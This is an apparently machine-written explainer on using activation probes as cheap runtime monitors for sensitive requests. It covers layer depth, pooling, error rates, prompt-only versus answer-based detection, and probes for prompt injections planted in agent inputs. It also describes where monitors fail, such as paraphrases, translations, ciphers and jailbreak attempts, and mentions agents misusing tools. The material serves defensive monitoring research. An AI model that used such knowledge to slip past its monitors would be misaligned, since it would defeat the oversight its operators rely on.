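# Early-layer probes as cheap runtime monitors for sensitive subject matter

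## What a probe reads and what it competes with

Companies that offer large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, have reason to notice when a request concerns a sensitive subject, such as a dangerous pathogen, a weapon, breaking into a computer network, or the private life of a named person. They usually check with a second program that reads the text. A probe takes less computation. It is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum, whose input is the numbers the model computes while processing the request. According to *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026), developers increasingly use probes as runtime monitors, which are checks that run while a model serves its users.

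A probe's usefulness as a monitor for sensitive subject matter depends on what information the model's activations contain when the probe reads them, and on how good the alternatives are.

### One prompt's path through the model

Suppose a user types "How does the measles vaccine work?" The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of several thousand numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which revises every token's list, partly by mixing in information from earlier tokens. The list for "vaccine" starts out much as it would in any other sentence, but some layers later it also contains some information about "measles" and about the sentence being a question. An activation is the list that the model computes for one token at one layer. Layer depth is a layer's position in the stack, given as a layer number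 or as a share of the total.

*Before the Choice* (2026) recorded the activations of Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, at the last token of each prompt, just before the answer began. This produced 62 lists of 5,376 numbers each, roughly one list per layer, or about 333,000 numbers for a single token. A typical probe uses only one of the 62 lists.

The model processes a request in two phases. During prefill, it computes the hidden states (another name for activations) of all the prompt tokens simultaneously, as *APT-LLM* (2025) describes. During decoding, it writes the answer one token at a time, using stored results from all the earlier tokens. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains this process in detail. At the end of prefill, the activations for every prompt token exist at every layer, but the model has not yet written any of the answer. A probe can score the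 prompt at that point, and the operator can refuse the request or order a closer check before the user sees anything. A decision made from the prompt alone, before the first token of the answer, is a pre-generation reading.

"Early" can mean shallow in the network or before the answer, and one does not imply the other. The last layer's activation at the last prompt token is deep but precedes the answer, while the third layer's activation at the answer's two-hundredth token is shallow but comes late. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, score user prompts from a middle layer, which is early in time but not in depth. The activation classifiers in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also work during generation. When the activations suggest that harmful text may be coming, the system pauses output to the user while a separate check decides.

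A probe that reads activations before the model answers gives the operator a chance to prevent the answer. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) studied probes for a different target, hallucination (fluent but false statements), and found that the model's own output confidence matched or beat them at every model size above 410 million parameters. This left probes with a narrow use, in cases where a request must be flagged before any output exists. Reading at a shallow layer saves substantial computation only if the model can stop there, because during prefill the remaining layers otherwise run in the same pass. Stopping early is possible with a sidecar model, a smaller second model that an operator runs alongside the main one only to read the smaller model's activations.

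### The formula

A linear probe computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number called the bias. The term w·h is the sum of the products of matching entries. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

If an activation has only three numbers, h = (2, −1, 0.5), and the probe has weights w = (1.5, 0.5, −1) and bias b = −1, the products are 3, −0.5 and −0.5, which add up to 2. Adding the bias gives 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73. The operator chooses the score threshold for flagging prompts. The probe flags this prompt at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9. A second prompt with h = (0.5, 1, 1) gives 0.25 before the bias and −0.75 after it, so its score is about 0.32 and the probe doesn't flag it at either threshold.

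To find w and b, engineers collect labeled texts, run them through the model, save the activations, and adjust the probe until its scores fit the labels as closely as possible. The penalty for each text is −ln p if it belongs to the target class and −ln(1 − p) if it does not, so confident mistakes get the largest penalties. The model's weights stay fixed. For one layer of Gemma 4 31B, a linear probe has 5,377 parameters to learn, while the model has about 31 billion. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes on about 70,000 prompts written by another model. Half of the prompts tried to elicit information about building biological weapons. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* notes that such synthetic training data are close to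 universal. A probe is therefore usually first applied to real users' writing after it is deployed.

The score p ranks texts, but one should be careful about treating it as a probability. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, found their probes imperfectly calibrated, so a score of 0.73 need not mean a 73% chance that the text contains what the probe is meant to detect. The threshold therefore has to come from test data.

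Probes began as a diagnostic tool. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted probes to many layers of image-recognition networks to learn what the layers did, without changing the networks. In one network, ResNet-50, the probe's error rate at naming the object in a picture fell from 99% at the raw input to 31% at the last block. The later layers had rearranged the information already in the pixels, without adding any, into a form that a weighted sum could pick up. Similarly, in a text model, all the words of a request are present at the input, but depth may change how easily a linear probe can tell what they are about.

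Probes became monitoring tools when researchers began using them to check requests rather than to study the network. Cunningham and colleagues tested probes on attempts to obtain bioweapons information, and McKenzie and colleagues tested them on conversations in which someone had much at stake. Work by Kramár and colleagues informed probes that Google DeepMind has deployed in Gemini. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists activation classifiers for cyber abuse among the improvements that came with GPT-5.6, as one layer of defence alongside trained refusals and other classifiers.

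### One verdict for many tokens

The formula scores one activation, but a prompt of 1,000 tokens has 1,000 of them at the chosen layer. Pooling turns them into a single score:

- Mean pooling averages the activations of all tokens and scores the average.
- Maximum pooling scores every token and keeps the highest score.
- Moving-average pooling keeps a running score, in which each new token counts for a fixed share and the past for the rest, and takes the highest value that the running score reaches.

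The choice of pooling method matters most when a dangerous passage sits inside a long harmless text. Suppose w·h + b equals 4 for ten consecutive tokens and −2 for the other 990. Mean pooling gives 0.13, barely above the 0.12 it would give without the ten tokens. Maximum pooling gives 0.98, but a single stray word scoring 4 would produce the same result. A moving average that gives each new token a weight of one half, the value Cunningham and colleagues used, reaches 0.98 on the run of ten but only about 0.55 on a single stray word.

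In their tests, the mean-pooled probe did worse than the smallest text classifier they tried, while the moving-average probe beat that classifier and the next size up. McKenzie and colleagues found instead that mean pooling was among their best methods and that maximum pooling trailed on most of their datasets. These results are compatible because a request for weapons information can be confined to one sentence, whereas whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of it. Maximum pooling nearly caught up on one set of medical dialogues, where particular words may have been enough to show the stakes.

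An operator can also read only the last token, since every earlier token can influence it. This consistently performed badly for McKenzie and colleagues. Cunningham and colleagues made it work by appending a question to the prompt that asked whether the text contained harmful biological information, then reading the activation at the end of that question. The added question requires some extra computation. Attention probes, which are more elaborate, learn from the data how much weight to give each token. In the high-stakes study, they slightly outperformed averaging across tokens on the development data.

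### Subject and intent

Suppose one person asks how the measles vaccine trains the immune system, and another asks for help altering the measles virus so that it spreads among vaccinated people. A subject detector should flag both requests because they concern the same pathogen, but an intent detector should flag only the second. For an intent detector, the vaccine question is what researchers call a hard negative, a harmless text that closely resembles the texts the detector is meant to flag.

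Much confusion about how well probes work comes from mixing up these two tasks. A detector that recognises virology perfectly will score badly if the test counts every flagged vaccine question as an error, but very well if the harmless half of the test consists of recipes and travel plans. Cybersecurity is even harder. Kramár and colleagues chose it as their test case partly because harmful cybersecurity prompts closely resemble common and valuable defensive requests, and somewhat resemble even more common requests for ordinary coding help.

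OpenAI's GPT-5.6 safeguards use separate components for the two tasks. A fast topical classifier, which works partly from activations in the two larger models of the family, decides whether a message concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. Only flagged content goes on to what OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, a language model trained to classify the response using a list of threats and block it if it is high-risk. OpenAI reports the same safeguards for the smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in its later system card for GPT-6 Astra.

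This division of labour seems especially sensible for probes. A request's wording nearly always shows its subject but may not show the sender's intent, since a virologist and an attacker can send the same sentence. OpenAI runs access programmes that may give vetted biology and security organisations help it withholds from others. Those decisions depend on who is asking, which a probe cannot reliably determine from the prompt's activations.

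### Counting errors

Two rates describe a detector at a given threshold. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts it flags. The miss rate is the share of targeted texts it fails to flag; many papers instead give the complement, called recall or the true positive rate. For example, OpenAI reports that its full cybersecurity monitoring system has 80.6% recall on a deliberately difficult test set, which is a miss rate of 19.4%. Recall alone is little use for judging a detector, because one that flags everything has perfect recall. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false positives.

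Because the targeted texts are very rare, even a low false positive rate can make most flags wrong. Cunningham and colleagues assume in their cost estimates that harmful inputs make up a negligible share of real traffic. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 prompts are harmful, and a detector catches 90% of them at a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 90 harmful prompts and 9,999 harmless ones, so about one flag in 112 is correct. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, about one flag in twelve is correct, and at 0.01%, nearly half are.

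That arithmetic limits what one can learn from AUROC, the most common summary figure. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random targeted text higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It averages over all false positive rates, and the range below 1%, where a detector that blocks users would have to operate, is only one hundredth of the scale. Although the probes of McKenzie and colleagues reached a mean AUROC above 0.91 on unfamiliar datasets, the best of them caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases at a 1% false positive rate, against 55% for the best text classifier.

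Cunningham and colleagues therefore report a log-space AUROC, which spaces the false positive rates logarithmically between 0.1% and 10%, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. These scores are not comparable with ordinary AUROC scores.

A detector with many false alarms can still be useful if a flag only triggers a second look. In a cascade, a detector that takes little compute screens everything and passes only the doubtful cases to one that takes more. McKenzie and colleagues judged that neither their probes nor most of the text classifiers could be used alone where false alarms reach users, but that false positive rates of 20 to 40% might be tolerable in a first filter. At 20%, about 200,000 of the million prompts above would need a second look, and the second detector could skip the other 800,000. The weakness of a cascade is that a harmful prompt the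 first detector misses never reaches the better one.

### The rivals

The simplest alternative to a probe is a keyword list. It takes almost no compute and anyone can inspect it, but it misses paraphrases, foreign languages and codes, and it flags every innocent use of a listed word. Probes are supposed to do better because activations reflect context, but they don't always. One of the high-stakes probes flagged a harmless question about fetching a food delivery through emergency exit doors, and stopped flagging it when McKenzie and colleagues removed the word "emergency".

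Text classifiers, which are separate models that judge text, are more serious competitors. A prompt classifier reads the request, an output classifier reads the answer, and an exchange classifier reads both. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) write in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* that a common way to catch harmful output is to have a second language model read the conversation.

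| Detector | What it reads | Earliest verdict | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | Words of the prompt or answer | On arrival of the text | Rewording, and harmless uses of listed words |
| Prompt classifier | Text of the request | Before the answer | Harm that appears only in the answer |
| Output classifier | Text of the answer | While the model writes | Context that only the request supplies |
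| Exchange classifier | Request and answer together | While the model writes | Facts outside the conversation |
| Probe on the prompt | The model's activations for the request | Before the answer | Harm that appears only in the answer |

Developers build text classifiers in two main ways. They can instruct an existing language model to judge the text, as Kramár and colleagues did with several Gemini models, or they can retrain a model for the task. McKenzie and colleagues retrained models by replacing the last layer, which normally chooses the next word, with a linear classifier and then training the whole network. The resulting classifier resembles a probe, but the operator has to run a separate model to use it. A probe on the main model needs only a tiny fraction of that computation because it reuses activations the main model has already computed.

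The fair comparison for a pre-generation probe is with a prompt classifier, because both work from the same text. An output classifier uses the model's output, which did not exist when the probe ran, so comparing it with a probe measures the benefit of waiting for that output as well as the quality of the detectors.

Some researchers have hoped that activations would also reveal things the text does not. Oldfield and colleagues tested this with monitors larger than ordinary probes. The monitors had to predict whether a model had changed its answer because of a user's hint, or because of an instruction planted in material it retrieved. Some monitors read the model's internal states from the original conversation. Others read the states the same model produced for a paraphrase of the conversation, the same words in a different format, or a replay with an added notice. Monitors that read the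 original states did best in every setting, but beat the strongest alternative by at most 0.014 AUROC.

Those targets concern the model's own conduct, where access to its internal states should help most. The subject of a request is a property of the text, so a probe's informational advantage is probably even smaller there. The case for using probes on sensitive subjects therefore rests mostly on compute savings and timing, and on a probe's use of a large model's understanding of the text, whereas a prompt classifier that runs on little compute has to rely on a small model's.

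## Layer-by-layer experiments: how deep a probe must read

A large model builds up its understanding of a prompt over its layers, so a probe on an early layer has less of that understanding to read than a probe on a middle layer. Models usually combine the pieces of a name within the first third of their layers, and on familiar test data even a first-layer probe can be right more than 94% of the time. On unfamiliar data, probes on the earliest layers generally do worse than probes on the middle ones. But nearly all of this evidence comes from probes for harm or malicious intent, and a probe that only detects the subject may work at an earlier layer.

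### How a name takes shape

*From Tokens to Words* (2024) explains that tokenizers keep common words whole and break rare ones into pieces. Names of pathogens, chemicals and private individuals are mostly rare, so they tend to reach the model in pieces that mean little separately. The model has to join the pieces, a process researchers call detokenization, before its activations can represent the name.

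Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, located where this happens in Llama 2 7B, a 32-layer model from Meta. They took words that the model normally reads as one token and split each into two pieces. Near the last layer, they compared the activation at the second piece with the activation for the intact word, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The model rebuilt "poor" well from "po" and "or", with a similarity of 0.91, but reached only 0.48 for "error" from "err" and "or". When the model failed to rebuild a word, its predictions of what came next also changed. After "advance" and "d", they included "raft" and "iet", as though the "d" had begun a new word.

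To find the layer responsible, the researchers reran failed examples with one component's output copied in from a successful example. Copying the output of the second layer's attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, worked best and closed 53% of the gap between failure and success. When the two examples had the same first piece but different second pieces, copying the attention output did almost nothing. Copying the output of the step after attention, which processes each token separately, then closed 53% of the gap. Attention therefore passes information about the first piece to the second, and the next step combines them.

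Twelve models from eight families joined the pieces of a word within the first 6 to 30% of their layers. Words split into three pieces needed about three more layers than words split into two, but each further piece added less than one layer. A linear probe on early activations predicted whether the model would rebuild a word, with an AUROC of 0.94 for words on their own and 0.97 for words in natural text.

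This method needs an intact, one-token version of each word for comparison, which rules out most of the names a monitor would look for. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) provides some evidence on names of several tokens (Llama 2 7B receives "Eiffel Tower" as four) and on long words such as "northeastern". For both, the early layers removed information about the preceding tokens from the activation at the last token, which suggests that the model had replaced them with a single unit. Llama 3 8B showed the same pattern for long words. Earlier work by Geva and colleagues, summarised in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025), also found that models build representations of names such as "Beats Music" in the early layers.

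A probe that reads activations perhaps a quarter of the way through the model can plausibly detect a name that appears in the prompt, but those activations may still contain little information about what the name refers to.

### Known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for where a model's activations show whether it can recall facts about something. They asked Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model with 26 layers, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

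They then passed the activation at the last token of each name through a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses an activation as many features, only a few of which are active at once. They gave each feature a separation score, which was the share of known names that activated it minus the share of unknown names that did. For features that mark unknown names, they reversed the subtraction. A feature that was active on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.85.

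The scores of the best features rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9, about a third of the way through the model, and then levelled off. Features from before the peak were worse at separating known names from unknown ones and tended to work for only some types, such as players but not songs. The best feature for unknown names was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men", while the best feature for known names was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men". Ferrando and colleagues found similar features in the larger Gemma 2 9B and in Llama 3.1 8B.

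The model also uses this signal. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model refused to answer almost all of 100 questions. However, the features indicate only whether a name is known, not who the person is, and nobody in this experiment trained them to distinguish between subjects such as pathogens and films.

In the same study, early attention steps combine a name's tokens at the name's last token. Much later steps, including two in layers 18 and 20, extract facts about the name and carry them to the end of the prompt. A shallow probe that reads only the prompt's last token may therefore miss information already present at the name, so pooling over all tokens is probably safer at shallow depths.

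Once names have formed, later layers relate them to the rest of the text. *LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the usual account, in which early layers capture vocabulary and grammar, middle layers capture abstract meaning, including harmfulness and malicious intent, and the final layers convert this into a form suited to predicting the next token. For that reason, Busigin and Pinter stopped before the last layer in their comparisons. These are tendencies with no sharp boundaries. *From Tokens to Words* notes, for example, that a model may store and retrieve a single word at more than one layer.

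### Malicious requests at three depths

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) report the most direct test of a very shallow probe. They trained simple classifiers to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones, using activations from the first, middle or last layer of three models. On held-out prompts from the same datasets, the first-layer probes classified 94 to 98% correctly, and the deeper probes more than 99%.

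They then turned to AdvBench, a collection of malicious requests that the probes had not met in training. Since AdvBench contains no harmless prompts, accuracy on it is just the share of requests that the probe caught:

| Monitored model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b-it | 24.0% | 38.4% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.3% | 31.7% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 32.5% | 46.0% | 43.4% |

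Moving the probe from the first layer to the middle improved results by 8 to 14 percentage points, but even the best probe in the table missed more than half of the attacks. Wang and colleagues conclude that probes at every depth had learned superficial patterns, such as phrasing and trigger words, and the similar failures across layers support this conclusion.

Each probe used a fixed threshold, so the share of attacks caught doesn't show whether a first-layer probe ranked attacks below harmless prompts or gave all unfamiliar text lower scores. A new threshold could compensate for the lower scores but not for the wrong ranking. An AUROC for each layer would have distinguished the two problems.

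The other weakness is that the first layer is an extreme choice. In Llama 2 7B, the main step in joining word pieces happens one layer later. A first-layer probe can use little more than the separate tokens, so its failure is weak evidence that a probe a fifth or a quarter of the way up would also fail. An operator hoping to save computation would more likely choose a depth in that range, which Wang and colleagues did not test.

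### Agreement across languages

One result from closer to that range comes from OmniGuard, a detector of harmful prompts that Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, built on Llama 3.3 70B. They wanted a probe that would work in languages missing from its training data, so they looked for the layer where a sentence and its translation have the most similar activations. Their score for each layer is

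U = (average similarity between a sentence and its own translation) − (average similarity between a sentence and the translation of a different one)

U subtracts the average similarity of mismatched pairs from that of true translations because activations at some layers are similar regardless of the text's meaning. If true translations averaged 0.8 and mismatched pairs 0.7, U would be only 0.1. Across 53 natural languages, U peaked at layer 57 of 81, about 70% of the way up. For 20 ciphers and encodings, such as base64, U was much lower at every layer.

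Verma and colleagues then trained the same small classifier on each of four layers and tested it on four collections of toxic and harmless text that together covered many languages. Average accuracy was 64.4% at layer 10, 73.4% at layer 57, 68.3% at layer 75 and 59.1% at the last layer. The layer 10 probe was thus nine points less accurate than the best probe, but five points more accurate than the one at the last layer. On a Ukrainian collection, accuracy was 65.5% at layer 10 and 51.2% at the last layer.

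The last layer therefore seems to be a poor default, at least across languages. The result also counts against very shallow probes for subject detection, although the experiment tested toxicity detection. An English question about anthrax and its Thai translation share a subject but few or no tokens. If their activations become similar only deep in the model, a probe trained on English at layer 10 will probably miss the Thai version. The operator would then have to add Thai training data or probe a deeper layer. Verma and colleagues tested no layers between 10 and 57, so it is unknown where accuracy starts to improve.

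### Agents and planted instructions

Two studies from autumn 2026 measured performance at every layer. Both concern agents, models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as email or a file system.

*Agent Safety From Within* (Jiao and Anderson, September 2026) fitted probes to each layer of Qwen3-4B, using records of agents' messages and tool calls from six safety benchmarks. It scored the probes by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of targets caught. Macro-F1 rose through the early layers, peaked at 80.9 at layer 22 of 36, and fell only slightly, to 79.0, by the last layer.

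Jiao and Anderson also distinguished harmful content in these records, which is visible in a message or an action, from unsafe tool use, which depends on how an action fits its context. An agent uses a tool unsafely if, for example, it pays an invoice that the user only asked it to review. To test for unsafe tool use, they built pairs of records with the same messages and final actions, changing only the description of the tool the agent called. Judged by their outputs, three guard models (text classifiers trained for safety) did no better than chance on these pairs.

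A simple readout of activations did far better. Jiao and Anderson took the average difference between the activations of unsafe and safe records, then scored each record by how far its activations lay in that direction. At the best layer, this score ranked the unsafe record above its safe partner 94% of the time in the guard models and 98% in general-purpose ones. The signal was strongest in the intermediate layers and weakened towards the final ones. When Jiao and Anderson made the same edit to the description of a tool that the agent never used, the readout's accuracy fell to near chance, so it was not just responding to missing text.

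The directions for harmful content and unsafe tool use were almost orthogonal, and each ranked the other's pairs less accurately than its own. The experiment didn't test whether subject and intent are similarly distinct, but that seems likely. If they are, a probe trained to recognise dangerous subjects would be a poor substitute for one trained to recognise dangerous intent.

In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) studied instructions that an attacker plants in material an agent reads, such as an email telling it to send money. They trained probes on two of four simulated applications, for example banking and Slack, and tested them on the other two. They checked whether each probe scored a moment with a planted instruction higher than the same moment without one.

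The earliest layers transferred worst to the new applications. The middle layer was best in three of the six models (Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma-4-31B) and within 0.04 AUROC of the best in two Nemotron models. In Qwen3.5-9B, the exception, the middle layer scored 0.08 below the best layers, which were early. Qwen3-8B did best in the middle, so this is not a trait of the Qwen family. These results probably mean that a rule of thumb about depth holds on average but can be wrong for a particular model, so an operator has to check.

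### Why familiar data give the wrong depth

A developer who trains a pathogen probe at every layer and finds it nearly perfect on held-out prompts by layer 5 cannot conclude that layer 5 is deep enough, because held-out scores may not show which layers will transfer. In the injection study, Kale and Vishwanath set aside a fifth of their training data to choose a layer, but scores were near 1.0 at most layers, so they could not use them to tell which layers would transfer. They therefore picked the layer closest to the middle among those within 0.005 of the best score.

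Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern. On familiar prompts, their first-layer probes scored 2 to 6 points lower than their middle-layer probes, a loss a developer might accept for a faster check. The middle-layer probes caught 1.4 to 1.6 times as many unfamiliar attacks as the first-layer probes.

A likely explanation is that training sets contain many accidental cues. If the harmful examples came from one source and the harmless ones from another, single words and phrases will separate them, and a probe at any layer can use these cues. A shallow probe has little else to use, but a probe in the middle of the model also has access to the meaning, and may rely on it if the training data make the cues useless.

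High accuracy at an early layer is therefore evidence that the training examples are easy to separate there, but only weak evidence that the probe will recognise the subject when it is worded differently. A developer who wants a shallow probe should choose the layer using prompts from a different source than the training examples, in a different style and preferably in another language.

### Reading every layer

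Some researchers avoid choosing a layer by reading all of them. SIREN, the detector in *LLM Safety From Within*, does so in several steps:

1. It averages the activations over all tokens at each layer and fits a linear probe to each average, with a penalty that pushes most of the probe's weights towards zero.
2. It keeps the entries with the largest remaining weights.
3. It multiplies each layer's entries by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how well that layer's probe did. The best layer gets 1 and the worst gets 0.
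4. It joins the results into one long list and trains a small neural network on it.

On Qwen3-4B, the best single-layer probes came from the middle of the model and reached an F1 of about 79, averaged over seven benchmarks of harmful prompts and answers. The full detector reached 86.7, compared with 83.4 for a guard model fine-tuned from the same base model. Weighting the layers by performance accounted for only about 1.3 points in the two smaller models where Jiao and colleagues tested it.

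The extra layers don't account for all of the gain of about eight points over a single layer. The single-layer probes were linear, while the combined detector ends in a neural network that can learn more complicated rules. A fairer test would give one middle layer the same kind of network.

Jiao and Anderson's study of agents is better controlled because they varied the number of layers read by one multi-layer detector. The detector scored 86.2 when it read all 36 layers of Qwen3-4B and 85.3 when it read only those up to layer 22. The last 14 layers added less than one point, so an operator who runs Qwen3-4B only to read its activations could discard them. Jiao and Anderson did not report results for a cut at layer 5 or 10, which would be better evidence of how well early layers work.

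Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) obtained a similar result for weapons in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They trained a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4 to detect attempts to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get past the model's safeguards, with the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded when the probe read activations from every layer, and more succeeded against every version that read fewer layers.

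This is the depth experiment closest to a real safeguard. It varied how many layers the probe read but did not compare early layers with late ones, so it cannot show whether the early layers contributed anything that the middle ones lacked. The probe also ran throughout the answer, so the figure does not describe a reading taken before generation. The result is discouraging for an operator who wants to stop at an early layer, because a probe that needs every layer cannot finish until the last one has run.

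### Subject needs less depth than intent, up to a point

The experiments differ in their models, data and measures, so the depths below are only roughly comparable.

| Study | What the readout detected | Closer to subject or intent | Where it worked best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busigin and Pinter | Word pieces joined into a word | Subject | First 6–30% of layers |
| Ferrando and colleagues | Known or unknown names | Subject | About 35%, then level |
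| Verma and colleagues | Toxic text in many languages | Mixed | About 70% |
| Jiao and colleagues | Harmful prompts and answers | Mixed | Middle layers |
| Jiao and Anderson | Unsafe conduct by agents | Intent | About 61% |
| Kale and Vishwanath | Planted instructions | Intent | Middle in three of six models |
| Wang and colleagues | Malicious requests | Intent | Middle in two of three models, last in one |

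The results closest to subject come from roughly the first third of the model's layers, and those closest to intent come from the middle layers or later. This is as one would expect, because the word "anthrax" reveals a subject as soon as the model has combined its tokens, but whether a question about anthrax is sinister depends on the rest of the sentence.

This evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Neither of the subject results comes from a monitor. Busigin and Pinter measured whether a word had formed, and Ferrando and colleagues measured whether the model knew a name. None of the seven studies trained a probe at each layer to detect a subject such as virology and then tested it on unfamiliar prompts. That experiment would settle how deep a subject probe must read.

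Some subjects can only be recognised in deeper layers. A user can ask about "the virus behind the disease that vaccination eradicated by 1980" without writing "smallpox". A probe that responds to the name will find none, and the model has to recall a fact before its activations can represent the virus. The facts that Ferrando and colleagues traced moved through the model in layers 18 and 20 of 26, well after the names had formed. Translations pose a similar problem, and ciphers probably a worse one. People who want to hide a subject are the most likely to write this way, so reading only early layers would hurt detection most on the requests that matter most.

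There is little reason to accept that loss when the probe reads the monitored model itself, because the middle layers run anyway. Reading only the early layers is worth considering mainly for a sidecar model. Even then, the evidence best supports stopping about 60% of the way up, and so far it covers only agents' conduct.

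## Prompt against answer: what can be known before generation

A probe at a deeper layer can use more of the model's understanding of a request, but no layer contains an answer that the model has not yet written. The prompt shows what the user is asking for, but not whether the model will refuse, misunderstand or comply. The right label for a prompt can therefore differ from the right label for the prompt and answer together. This difference matters little for a detector that only identifies subject matter, but a great deal for one meant to prevent harmful answers.

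### How the two labels come apart

*Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study by Microsoft and the interpretability company Goodfire, reports annotators' ratings of 1,250 prompts and the answers that GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 gave. One prompt asked for help writing an article about carrying out a mass shooting. GPT-4 declined in a single sentence, so the exchange was harmless even though the prompt was harmful. Another prompt, itself harmless, stated that the thumbscrew was an early modern torture device. GPT-4 replied by describing how it crushes fingers and breaks bones, and the annotators rated that answer as harmful.

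| | Harmless answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompt | 623 | 9 |
| Harmful prompt | 581 | 37 |

A perfect prompt classifier would have blocked 581 harmless exchanges to stop 37 harmful ones, and would still have missed nine other harmful ones. The annotators wrote many of the prompts to be harmful, so these proportions don't represent ordinary traffic.

Even for a single model, a prompt may not determine the outcome, because models usually choose each token partly at random. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests. Each model answered each request 20 times, with different random seeds and temperatures (the temperature sets how random the choice of tokens is). A judge model sorted the answers into refusals, partial answers and full compliance. For 18 to 28% of requests, depending on the model, the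 20 answers did not all get the same label, although some of that variation came from the judge. For these requests, a detector that sees only the prompt can at best give the correct probability of each outcome. For the rest, the request and the model together seem to determine the outcome, so a detector could in principle predict it accurately.

In *Context-Answer Metamodels* (2026), He and Jiralerspong trained networks to predict Qwen3.5-9B's average activation over an answer from its activations for the prompt, using 500,000 prompts with four sampled answers each. The best network explained 88% of the variation between prompts, and 76% on an unfamiliar collection of prompts that provoke odd behaviour. These figures are for the mean of the four answers, so they leave out most of the differences among answers to the same prompt. When He and Jiralerspong predicted bad behaviour from the forecasts,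 every method that used only the prompt had to give all four answers the same score.

One result is encouraging for sidecar models. With 100,000 training prompts, activations from the older Qwen2.5-7B explained 81% of the variation in Qwen3.5-9B's answers, compared with 86% for Qwen3.5-9B's own activations.

### How much the answer adds

The most direct comparison of prompts with answers is *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers gave 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and obtained 41,944 usable prompt-answer pairs. A Gemini model classified each answer by whether it complied with a malicious intent. On a sample of 1,050 pairs, its labels matched those of two human annotators 95% and 93% of the time.

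The source datasets labelled 53% of the prompts malicious, but only 3.7% of the answers were harmful. The prompt and exchange labels agreed on 50.5% of pairs. That figure probably overstates the problem for weapons or pathogens, because about 84% of the malicious prompts were prompt injections. These are texts that try to override a model's instructions, and they need not ask for anything dangerous. The Microsoft data do not have this weakness, and the great majority of harmful prompts in them also got harmless answers.

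Whether a prompt drew a harmful answer also depended heavily on the model. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful answer from at least one model, 159 did so from exactly one and only 18 from all seven. A classifier given only the prompt must assign it the same score whichever model answers. Even if it flagged exactly those 509 prompts, about 57% of the flagged exchanges across the seven models would be harmless. This limit does not apply to a probe on the monitored model, since the activations it uses may reflect that model's tendency to refuse.

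Mishra and colleagues then fine-tuned five text classifiers on prompts paired with their full answers, and tested the classifiers on prompts with and without the answers. Their main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which averages precision, the share of flags that are correct, over all levels of recall. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.036, the share of cases in this data that are harmful. This makes AUPRC stricter than AUROC when harmful cases are rare.

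| Classifier | AUPRC, prompt only | AUPRC, full answer | F1, prompt only | F1, full answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.444 | 0.683 | 0.528 | 0.695 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.459 | 0.646 | 0.543 | 0.675 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.379 | 0.685 | 0.536 | 0.655 |
| LAYA | 0.510 | 0.706 | 0.538 | 0.654 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.052 | 0.885 | 0.132 | 0.807 |

Four of the classifiers had an F1 of 0.53 to 0.54 when given only the prompt, and 0.65 to 0.70 when also given the full answer. With only the prompt, more than half of the exchanges they flagged were harmless. Llama Guard did little better than guessing from the prompt alone, but was the best of the five once it had the answer.

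To find out how early the answer becomes informative, the researchers ran the classifiers on the first 0% to 100% of its tokens, in steps of 10%. By 30%, the classifiers had reached about 85 to 95% of their full-answer AUPRC. Four of the five had made most of their gain by 10%. This makes sense because a model that refuses usually does so in its opening words.

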